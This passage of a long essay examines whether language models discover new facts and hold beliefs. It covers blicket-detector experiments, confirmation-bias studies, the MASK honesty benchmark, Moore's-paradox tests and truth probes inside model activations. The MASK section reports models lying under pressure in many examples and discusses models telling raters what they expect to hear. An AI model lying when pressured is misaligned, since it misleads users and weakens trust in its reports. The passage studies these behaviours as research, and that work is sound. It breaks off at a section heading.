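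Early AI systems did much worse. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, trained reinforcement learning agents for up to three million steps. The agents mastered the arrangements they had trained on but did poorly on any that the researchers had held back. A system that copied recorded actions did very badly because it didn't take into account the results of earlier tests, on which the best next test depends. Two language models of the time, GPT-3 and PaLM, could not work out the causal structure from written observations, according to the summary in Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*.

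The copying system's failure illustrates the difference between transmission and discovery well, but it doesn't carry over to today's language models. A language model has access to the whole record of earlier tests, so it can copy how a good experimenter chooses the next test based on the results so far. This is much more useful than copying any particular test.

### Counting the hypotheses

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared adults with language models on a detector with four objects. Two of the original sceptics, Yiu and Gopnik, were co-authors. The team called the blickets "nexioms" so that people would bring fewer expectations to the task. After exploring, participants said which objects were nexioms and which of the two rules applied.

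Each object either is or is not a nexiom, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of nexioms. Each set can go with either rule, which makes 32 hypotheses. If N hypotheses fit the results before a test and M fit them afterwards, the information gained, in bits, is

log₂(N/M)

Going from 32 hypotheses to one takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A test has only two outcomes, so it can be expected to gain at most one bit, and no strategy can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests. (If there is only one nexiom, the two rules predict exactly the same results and no test can tell them apart. Kosoy and colleagues left such cases out of their count of hypotheses, and the language models in the new study always faced two nexioms.)

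Suppose A and B are the nexioms, and the machine never lights up without a nexiom on it. A learner who tries the objects one at a time makes very different progress under the two rules.

| Tests so far | Hypotheses left, disjunctive rule | Hypotheses left, conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 |
| A | 9 | 23 |
| A, B | 4 | 18 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 15 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 13 |

Four tests yield all five bits under the disjunctive rule but only 1.3 bits under the conjunctive rule, where the machine stays dark every time. Testing A and B together would then identify the correct hypothesis, but testing C and D together would rule out only one of the 13 that remain.

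The conjunctive rule is hard here mainly because of which combinations the learner tried first. A learner who instead leaves out one object at a time, putting all the others on the detector, identifies the conjunctive rule completely in four tests. Under the disjunctive rule, the same tests would still leave 11 hypotheses. Since learners don't know the rule in advance, they do best by mixing small and large combinations and using each result to choose the next test.

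### Adults against models

Earlier experiments had found that adults are worse than young children at recognising conjunctive rules, but the adults in those experiments only watched. Samiei and colleagues recruited 306 adults and divided them equally among three conditions. Active explorers chose their own tests and saw the results. Passive observers watched a paired explorer's tests. Passive proposers thought up their own tests but saw the results of a paired explorer's tests.

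With a conjunctive rule, 69% of explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of observers and 12% of proposers. Guessing at random among the 16 possible sets would succeed about 6% of the time. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests helps only when learners see the results of the tests they planned. That seems right but incomplete, because seeing outcomes from somebody else's tests may also have confused the proposers and lowered their success rate.

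The passive observers are the closest human parallel to a model that has just finished imitation training, because the model learned from descriptions of many experiments it didn't choose. The observers did worse than the explorers, but many still found the answer, so watching other people's tests makes discovery harder, though not impossible.

Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the explorers' role, with 24 trials under each rule. A trial counted as solved only if the model correctly identified both the objects and the rule.

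| | Solved, disjunctive | Solved, conjunctive | Average tests in solved conjunctive trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

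GPT-5 solved 92% of the conjunctive trials and the adults solved 67%. The comparison is a little uneven, because the model's 24 trials were six arrangements repeated four times with its randomness set to zero, so they are not 24 independent results. Still, a language model from 2025 could find out something it had not learned from any text. All the other models scored below the adults on the conjunctive rule, most of them far below.

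Samiei and colleagues put more weight on efficiency. The best human explorers needed 8.5 tests on average to solve the conjunctive rule, about two fewer than GPT-5, and they narrowed down the hypotheses faster than any model. But these were six people chosen because they had got everything right. GPT-5 was slightly more efficient than the average adult who solved the problem. A low number of tests can also mean that someone stopped too soon, as many of the adults who failed probably did. Adults averaged 9.6 tests on the conjunctive rule overall and 11.2 when they succeeded, which implies that those who failed averaged only about six.

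The researchers also write that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because only people took part in the passive conditions they describe. The results do show that the freedom to experiment was not enough for most of the models. DeepSeek Chat had the same choices as GPT-5 and solved one conjunctive trial.

### The habit of looking for agreement

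According to Alderete and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found that language models reliably inferred disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones, much as adults do and unlike young children. A system trained on text by adults might well pick up adults' expectations about causes, so the result is some evidence that imitation shapes how models inquire as well as what they say.

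The expectation can be reasonable. Gopnik makes this point about scientists in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. Someone with long experience of how things usually work should want a lot of evidence before giving up a well-confirmed assumption, and children do better on unusual problems partly because they have fewer such assumptions to give up. The expectation becomes a fault when a learner keeps it after the evidence has ruled it out, or never runs the test that would rule it out.

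Peter Wason studied this second failing in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would tend to propose 8, 10, 12, hear "yes", and grow more confident. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong, because the answer would also have been "yes". Of 29 participants, six got the rule right at their first announcement. For every test that fitted their current guess, those six had made 1.79 that went against it, while the others had made 0.24.

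*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on a version of this experiment, with a range of hidden rules and up to 45 turns. All 11 ran fewer tests that went against their guesses than tests that fitted them, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that ran more disconfirming tests tended to succeed more often.

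Letting a model reason in writing before it answered raised its success rate but did not stop it from favoring tests that fit its guess. With written reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of the problems instead of 33%, but its ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. It drew better conclusions from tests that were, if anything, worse chosen. Written reasoning can also be biased in how it weighs evidence. The ratio is an imperfect measure, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a test that fits the guess can refute it. The hidden rules in their experiment were mostly broad, so the disconfirming tests were usually the informative ones.

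Two remedies that psychologists had developed for people also helped the models. One is to propose a triple that reverses a feature of the last one. The other is to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so that a "no" is evidence about the second rule. Across the six models that reasoned in writing, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. They were less reliable for models that answered directly, and the two-rule instruction cut Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10%.

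Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the behaviour that the instructions had produced. The fine-tuned models showed less confirmation bias on the blicket test and solved it more often, although the test was not in their training. They also became better at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. So models can learn to look for counterevidence by imitating examples that show this habit, and they can apply it to tasks that the examples did not cover.

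In all these experiments the hidden rule stays the same. Alderete and colleagues, at the company Amigo AI, changed it partway through. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a blicket detector and described only the conjunctive and disjunctive rules, so that the model would have to notice when a rule it had already worked out no longer held. They compared the plain model with two versions that had extra software around it. One version guided the model through set stages, from trying single objects to checking its conclusion. The other added monitors that alerted the model to signs that its assumptions no longer fitted. Over 1,085 trials, the guided stages accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy. The monitors mainly stopped the model from settling on an outdated rule.

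This is a useful engineering result, but it is only weak evidence that the model itself is open-minded. People had written the monitors in advance, and one of them effectively checked whether a rule that used to work had stopped working. The extra software did not reliably help when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time, two possibilities that four-year-olds had checked without anyone suggesting them.

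### A skill of inquiry or an aim

Gopnik has kept to the original view as models have improved. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which organise what many people know. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and co-author of the paper, describes language models elsewhere as "a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025). Farrell and colleagues write that the models produce falsehoods because they "have no conception of truth and falsity". They do not think that truth-finding is beyond machines in principle, since human brains manage it. They say that some systems, for example in robotics, are attempting it, but that all are far from human ability.

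In the interview, recorded in October 2025, Cowen objected that reasoning models now solve problems nobody has seen before. Gopnik answered that they pick up patterns in the steps people have taken to solve problems and reproduce those steps in new cases. Gopnik said the models are trained to produce what people will like, which "isn't about truth". Gopnik would be impressed by a model that designed experiments and learned something about the world that the people around it did not know. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) still maintains that children have abilities AI lacks.

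The detector experiments bear directly on this answer. GPT-5 designed tests and learned which objects were nexioms. That falls short of Gopnik's standard, because the researchers already knew the answer, but so does every child who has ever solved a blicket detector. If the children's performance is evidence of truth-seeking, it is hard to see why the same performance by a model should count for nothing. (Models trained with reinforcement learning have also made discoveries in mathematics that nobody knew, although not by experimenting on the physical world.)

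Gopnik could reply that GPT-5 was reproducing a pattern of inquiry it had learned from human text, and this may well be true. But that doesn't mean the model was only transmitting what people already knew. Human scientists also learn from other people how to vary one thing at a time and look for counterexamples, and their results aren't hearsay, because they depend on what the scientists observe. GPT-5 likewise had to get its answer from the machine, because no text contained it.

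A better reason for doubt is that a system can be able to investigate well without tending to do so. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of computer-generated problems for reinforcement learning, includes blicket puzzles. In each one, a model has to work out from several test results whether a new combination will turn the detector on, leave it off, or whether the evidence is insufficient, and a program checks the answer. A model could get very good at these puzzles, and even learn to recognise when evidence is insufficient, while still handling evidence carelessly everywhere else. If models have been trained on puzzles like these, high scores on the detector are weaker evidence of how they handle other questions.

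Kosoy and colleagues noticed a related difficulty when considering how to train an artificial agent to explore. An agent rewarded for turning the detector on will put every object on it and learn nothing about which ones matter. An agent rewarded for naming the blickets will run only the tests it needs for that, so it will never find out whether order makes a difference. Both agents stop exploring once they have done enough to earn the reward, whereas the children kept exploring after they had turned the detector on.

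This suggests that we can tell an aim from a skill by checking whether the inquiry continues when the task no longer demands it, or when the task's description is wrong. The evidence favours the children on that test, but by less than it first appears. The experimenter had invited them to keep trying things. Many adults also stop early, as the failed explorers and most of Wason's participants did, yet we wouldn't say that adults have no interest in the truth. The models' disposition to look for counterevidence is weak and depends heavily on instructions, but a simple instruction or some fine-tuning strengthens it.

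Truth-seeking also may not require a demanding kind of aim. For Shah and Velleman, a mechanism that adjusts a state to the evidence is enough, even without an intention to get things right. GPT-5's guesses seem to meet this condition while it works on the detector, since it drops hypotheses that the results rule out and ends up with the right one.

The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that language models can only transmit what people already know. A narrower claim still holds, at least for models trained on text alone, because predicting text does not reward a model for testing what people take for granted. Nexioms are a poor test of this narrower claim because the researchers invented them, so the models had inherited no opinion about them. But the models had inherited an expectation about the kind of rule to look for, and when the evidence went against it, five of the six did worse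 than the average adult.

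## Behavioural tests of whether a model has beliefs

A natural explanation of GPT-5's tests on the blicket detector is that it believed some objects were nexioms and wanted to identify the rest. Interpretationists such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if explanations like this predict its behaviour well. Dennett wrote in 1981, in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply a version of this view to ChatGPT. Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?* that, in this version, the right account of a system's beliefs and desires is the one that best combines accuracy, precision and ease of use in predicting what the system does.

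### Belief without an aim at truth

Interpretationism allows a definition of honesty that doesn't mention training. A model believes a claim if the best account of its behaviour as a whole includes that belief, and it is honest if it states only what it believes in this sense. Interpretationists don't require that anything regulate a belief for truth, but truth still matters indirectly because a rational agent responds to evidence.

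The definition only works if the account also draws on what the model says in other circumstances and what it does. If a single statement were our only evidence of what the model believed, the best account would be that it believed whatever it said, and it could never lie.

In *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to the idea, which Gopnik shares, that language models are cultural technologies. They think this idea is compatible with models writing new text, since that text can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. The idea is harder to defend when a model makes up a name for something new, because no earlier author used that name for that thing. If the model had beliefs and intentions, they would explain how the name gets its reference.

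The main worry is that interpretationism attributes beliefs too easily. Berger and Dung describe a GPT model that, when asked what made it anxious, wrote about public speaking, a racing heart and sweating palms, although it has no body. If the best interpretation of this answer is that the model believes it has stage fright, anyone can give a model a new belief by writing a prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily changes a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

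An interpretationist can answer that the stage-fright account predicts badly once the conversation changes, for instance when someone asks the same model whether it has a body. Berger and Dung report a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers that a model that never drops a character has that character's beliefs and is no longer just playing a role. How persistently it has to stay in character is an open question. The proposal deals well with brief roles, but it implies that a model trained never to stop playing a flat-earther would believe that the earth is flat. That may be right, since the model would also give advice as if the earth were flat.

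Chalmers calls a state that meets the interpretationist standard a "quasi-belief" and leaves open whether it is a real belief. Quasi-beliefs may be enough for deciding whether to trust a model. If a state predicts what a model will do and the model misreports that state, the report will mislead users whether or not the state is a real belief.

### MASK: comparing statements with beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, applies a simple version of this idea. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and each goes through four steps.

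1. The researchers choose a proposition with a known answer, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
2. They ask the model about it neutrally, three times. If the answers agree and the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they ask two related questions, and those answers must fit too. If everything is consistent, they record the answer as the model's belief, B. Otherwise they record that it has no belief.
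3. In a separate conversation, they give the model a reason to say something false. It may be playing a political campaigner on the phone to a voter, or continuing a draft that already contains a falsehood. They record what it asserts about the proposition as its statement, S.
4. They compare S with B, and B with the facts. If S differs from B, the model has lied. If B differs from the facts, the model is inaccurate.

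A second language model labels each response according to what it says about the proposition. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the model's 86.4% of the time.

Ten well-known models of early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of examples, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lying least and Grok 2 most. No model in the paper's main comparison stated its belief outright in more than 46% of examples, because models often evaded the question. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which the researchers take as a sign that models have beliefs worth studying.

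That last finding may explain some of the negative correlation with honesty. MASK scores honesty as 1 − P(lie), and an example cannot count as a lie if the model has no recorded belief. Suppose two models each contradict 40% of their beliefs under pressure, but the smaller one has consistent beliefs about 60% of the propositions and the larger one about 90%. The smaller model will lie in 24% of examples and the larger in 36%, although both contradict their beliefs at the same rate.

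Newer models vary much more in honesty. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a replication with seven newer models, reports that accuracy still rises with compute and that most of the new models are at or below the old trend line for honesty. Two are far above it and are also among the most accurate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in 2026. Other models trained with a lot of compute still do badly, so the difference probably comes from choices developers make after imitation training.

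High scores need careful interpretation, though, because a model can avoid lying without telling the truth. It might decline to write disinformation, for example, which is often the right thing to do. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on the 500 private examples, reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a model with an honesty score of 95% might state its belief in only about two-thirds of the examples.

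### Whether a consistent answer is a belief

MASK assumes that a model believes an answer if it gives that answer consistently when nobody is pressuring it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions an internal state should meet to count as a belief. The state should usually be true on matters where we would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other beliefs, appear across different subjects, and guide behaviour. MASK measures accuracy separately and uses two related questions as a brief test of whether the answers fit together, but it doesn't test whether the belief guides any decision.

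A model can give consistent answers for reasons other than belief. One that had learned to say what raters expect would give the expected answer all five times. MASK would record that answer as the model's belief, and would count the model as honest if it repeated the answer under pressure. The same would happen with a model that had the "strategic delusion" Evans and colleagues describe.

Pressure could also change what the model believes, in which case a difference between S and B would not be a lie. The researchers tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claimed to present new evidence. After GPT-4o responded under pressure, they also asked it whether what it had said was true, using wording meant to take it out of its role. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is fairly good evidence that the model could still give its original answer immediately after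 contradicting it.

But the follow-up question also returns the model to its default assistant persona, so it can't show whether the model was lying or playing a character who lies. By Scale Labs' count, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those about disinformation, include an explicit request to take a position against the model's beliefs. A copywriter who follows such a brief does something wrong if the text will deceive people, but isn't trying to deceive the client. MASK's definition of lying requires an intent to make someone believe the statement. The researchers built that intent into the scenarios and did not check whether the model had it.

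There is some evidence that the models' choices reflect something like a preference. The researchers asked models to compare outcomes such as falsifying a financial report and returning a lost wallet with all its cash. Models that put more value on the honest outcomes lied less often on MASK. An interpretationist would expect this, because interpretationism holds that beliefs and desires together explain behaviour.

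In 27% of the private examples, MASK includes no question about the model's beliefs, because the prompt contains the relevant fact. The researchers assume that a model believes what it has just read. This seems reasonable for a short, plain prompt, but it is another assumption about belief that the benchmark does not test.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder test the condition that MASK leaves out, by asking whether a model's decisions and stated probabilities reflect the same belief. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who the hidden werewolves are. In the third, the model forecast which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the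 higher average result.

Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, for example that a certain player was a werewolf, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. Twelve of the decisions were the same four problems in three different forms. Take a bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses one point if it does not. If p is the probability of the event, the expected gain is

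rp − (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, one should accept the bet whenever the probability is above 20%. The same threshold applies if the question says that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or simply says to screen anyone whose probability is at least 20%. A model with a settled degree of belief should treat all three questions alike.

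Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each model has one hidden number for each case, z, between 0 and 1, which represents its degree of belief. They modelled the chance of a "yes" decision as

log [Pr(yes)/(1 − Pr(yes))] = α + β log [z/(1 − z)]

with β above zero, so that a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. The values of α and β can differ between questions, but z has to be the same for all 16. They estimated z from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

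For the most capable models, the equation's predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. They also stayed accurate for the best models when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on two domains and two forms of question, then tested it on the third domain and third form. This test matters because a flexible enough formula can match almost any behaviour in the data it was fitted to.

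When the best models were asked for a single probability, that answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Weaker models were less coherent, and their probability threshold for accepting a bet was often higher than for an equivalent decision in another form. People show similar framing effects, and few would conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

These results support MASK's assumption for capable models, since what they say when asked neutrally is a good guide to what they will decide. But the experiment gave the models no reason to misreport. It also measured coherence, so a model whose estimates were consistently wrong could score as well as one that was usually right. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

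Every question included an instruction to reason in writing before answering, so some of the coherence may come from the model writing down an estimate and then applying the rule in the question. In a further experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five passages of reasoning about each case and then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which passage came before. The model had settled part of its view before it started reasoning and formed the rest as it reasoned.

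Some beliefs may belong to a particular conversation more than to the model in general. MASK uses neutral questions in one conversation and pressure in another. This makes little difference for a plain fact that the model gives every time, but on an uncertain question the model might simply have reached different conclusions in the two conversations.

The role-play objection is also weaker here than for the model with stage fright, because a character invented for one prompt is unlikely to produce the same pattern in kidney screening, a party game and social science. The default assistant could produce it, since it is present in all three, and under Chalmers's proposal a character that persistent really has its beliefs.

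### Moore's paradox and what assertion requires

Honesty also involves assertion, and a speaker who understands assertion should see that stating something presents it as one's belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. The usual explanation is that saying "it is raining" represents the speaker as believing it, which the rest of the sentence denies. Someone who reads "it is raining" from a worksheet hasn't vouched for it, and so can sensibly add "but I don't believe it".

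In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise that it is odd to assert something while denying that you believe it. They used 200 propositions and 12 models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models of up to 36 billion parameters. For each proposition, they asked whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Like people, the models generally rated such sentences as more sensible than outright contradictions but less sensible than ordinary sentences. Rewording the sentences made little difference.

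The researchers then kept the sentence but changed the situation. In the new situation, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet aloud and add a comment. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often models said that Robin made sense.

| Sentence | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" (Robin reads the first part) | +53 | +40 |
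| An ordinary sentence with the same first part | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (Robin reads none of it) | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting made only one of the odd sentences acceptable, the one in which Robin was reading. The models were therefore responding to what Robin was doing with the words, which is good evidence that they grasp something about assertion.

Zheng and colleagues also asked how the models reach these judgements. Philosophers disagree about whether people should assert only what they believe (the belief norm) or only what they have good grounds for (the justification norm). The two norms conflict when Robin has inspection results showing that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot shake the feeling that it will break. The justification norm allows Robin to say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is", while the belief norm has Robin say that it is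 not safe. When asked what Robin would say in cases like this, most of the models followed the belief norm. They treated Robin as someone who reports a belief even when the evidence is against it, which is honest but not very truth-seeking.

A listener who understood Robin this way should be able to work backwards from the sentence to the situation. If u is what Robin says and s is a possible situation, then

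P(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P(u | s)

so if Robin would never say u in some situation, hearing u should rule that situation out. Zheng and colleagues asked each model both questions about 12 situations, and the answers often didn't match. Many models said that Robin would not use the Moorean sentence about the skywalk, then named the skywalk as a likely reason for hearing it. Without written reasoning, models accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. With it, they accepted between 27% and 58%.

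The models' written reasoning suggests that they used another method. When the sentence had no context, 70% of the passages rejected it after stating a rule, either by naming Moore's paradox or by saying that sincere assertion implies belief. When it had context, the models usually found another reading, such as that Robin was only reporting what some notes said. The researchers found no passage that reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what Robin could properly assert. They conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

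This conclusion may be slightly too strong. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A listener also has to explain a very odd sentence somehow, and "perhaps Robin is frightened of the skywalk" is a sensible guess even if the listener would have expected Robin to say something else. It would help to know how often people's answers to the two questions match. The largest proprietary models might also do better than the ones in the study.

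None of this shows whether the models have beliefs. A system could learn from philosophy papers that assertion implies belief without having any beliefs. Conversely, a young child can presumably believe that it is raining long before being able to say what is wrong with Robin's sentence. All the questions were about Robin, so the study did not test whether a model's own assertions follow the norm it applies to other speakers. Testing that would require an independent way to find out what the model believes, possibly by examining its internal activations.

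## Probes for truth inside a model

Researchers can read and change any number inside a language model whose weights are public, which nobody can do with a human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this access makes up for some of the limits of behavioural tests. An experimenter can learn what a person really expects by paying them for accurate forecasts, but there is little reason to think a model cares about money. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking instead for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and whose result the model uses to produce text. Such a mechanism could help a model predict text, since true statements tend to appear near other true ones.

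A model splits text into short pieces and gives each piece a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer updates them with information from earlier in the text. Researchers call the numbers in these vectors the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the vector for the full stop can contain information from the whole sentence. If the model has computed whether the sentence is true, that vector may contain the result.

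### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard linear probe. They run true and false statements through a model and record the vector h at the end of each one, at a chosen layer. With μ as the average of these vectors, the probe's estimate that a statement is true is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w so that p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, while the language model stays fixed. The vector w is the truth direction, because moving h along it raises p.

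A simpler method needs no fitting. If m₁ is the average vector of the true statements and m₀ that of the false ones, the difference-of-means direction is d = m₁ − m₀, and the probe calls a statement true when

d · h > d · (m₁ + m₀)/2

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then d is (2, −1) and the threshold is 2.5. A new statement at (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as true.

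*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) compared these methods on medical questions. The difference of means did as well as the fitted probe, and a small neural network added no meaningful gain, so the information the probes used lay roughly along a straight line.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score near 0 means the probe separates true from false almost perfectly but ranks the false statements higher.

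### Early results and their problems

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained nonlinear probes (small neural networks) on statements about five subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested them on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger Llama model and got accuracies between 69% and 97%. They then added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three late layers.

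| Statements in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% to 83% |
| Their negations, with almost no negated sentences in training | 37% to 41% |
| Their negations, after training on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies | 53% to 60% |

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. This feature may be whether the words in a sentence usually appear together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without a "not". Training on more negations would probably have produced better probes, but it would not have ruled out every other feature that correlates with truth. Researchers need undisputed facts to label the training statements, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such facts "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with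 "believed by most Westerners".

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and makes two texts from it, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It then looks for a probe p that minimises, summed over many questions,

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second part rules out answering 50% to everything. The method is attractive because it needs no labels, so it could in principle find out what a model knows about questions that no person can answer.

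*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that truth shares this structure with any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. If f is 1 where the feature is present and 0 where it is absent, a probe can give p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, which is the best that even a perfect truth probe can do.

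This proof shows only that such probes exist, and training might still favour truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Methods without labels had classified the reviews well on the plain prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra word, and many of the probes detected with perfect accuracy which word had been added. In another experiment, the prompt included a random verdict on the review from an expert named Alice, and the methods found her verdict instead of the review's sentiment.

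The information about the reviews was still in the activations, but it was less prominent than Alice's opinion. The prompt also claimed that everyone agrees with Alice, which may have given the model some reason to accept her verdict. That doesn't explain the results with bananas and sheds, and it is less convincing for a third experiment, in which the prompt only described Alice's general outlook. Almost half the probes in that experiment learned her view on the affected questions, although they differed from the others only in their random starting points. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same difficulty telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

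Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether models use the directions that probes find. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations along a difference-of-means direction, from the "true" side to the "false" side or the reverse. The shifts changed the model's answers. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. But Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction for statements about cities differed from the direction for the same statements with "not" added.

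### Two directions, and how they change between layers

Bürger and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation of the failure on negations. They proposed that truth occupies two directions, one that separates true from false statements whatever their form, and one that does so for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If G is the general direction and P the one that depends on polarity, then roughly

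h = μ + tG + tsP

Among affirmative statements, the difference between the averages for true and false is 2(G + P). A negated statement differs from the average by t(G − P), so its score on an affirmative-only probe is

2t(G + P) · (G − P) = 2t(|G|² − |P|²)

The probe therefore gets negations right if G is the longer vector and gets them backwards if P is.

Poulis and colleagues found that whether a truth probe generalizes to negated statements can depend on the layer. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 to layer 10 the probes were almost perfect on the affirmative statements but had an AUROC near zero on the negated ones. In the middle layers they did well on both. The general truth direction also strengthened relative to the one that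 depends on polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). At layer 7 the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. They were level at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and after that the general direction accounted for more.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting feature of how it represents truth. This favors probes in later layers, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers close to the end of their model. They also used an older model without chat training, a different kind of probe and more varied sentences, and any of these could account for the difference.

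### When the direction shifts

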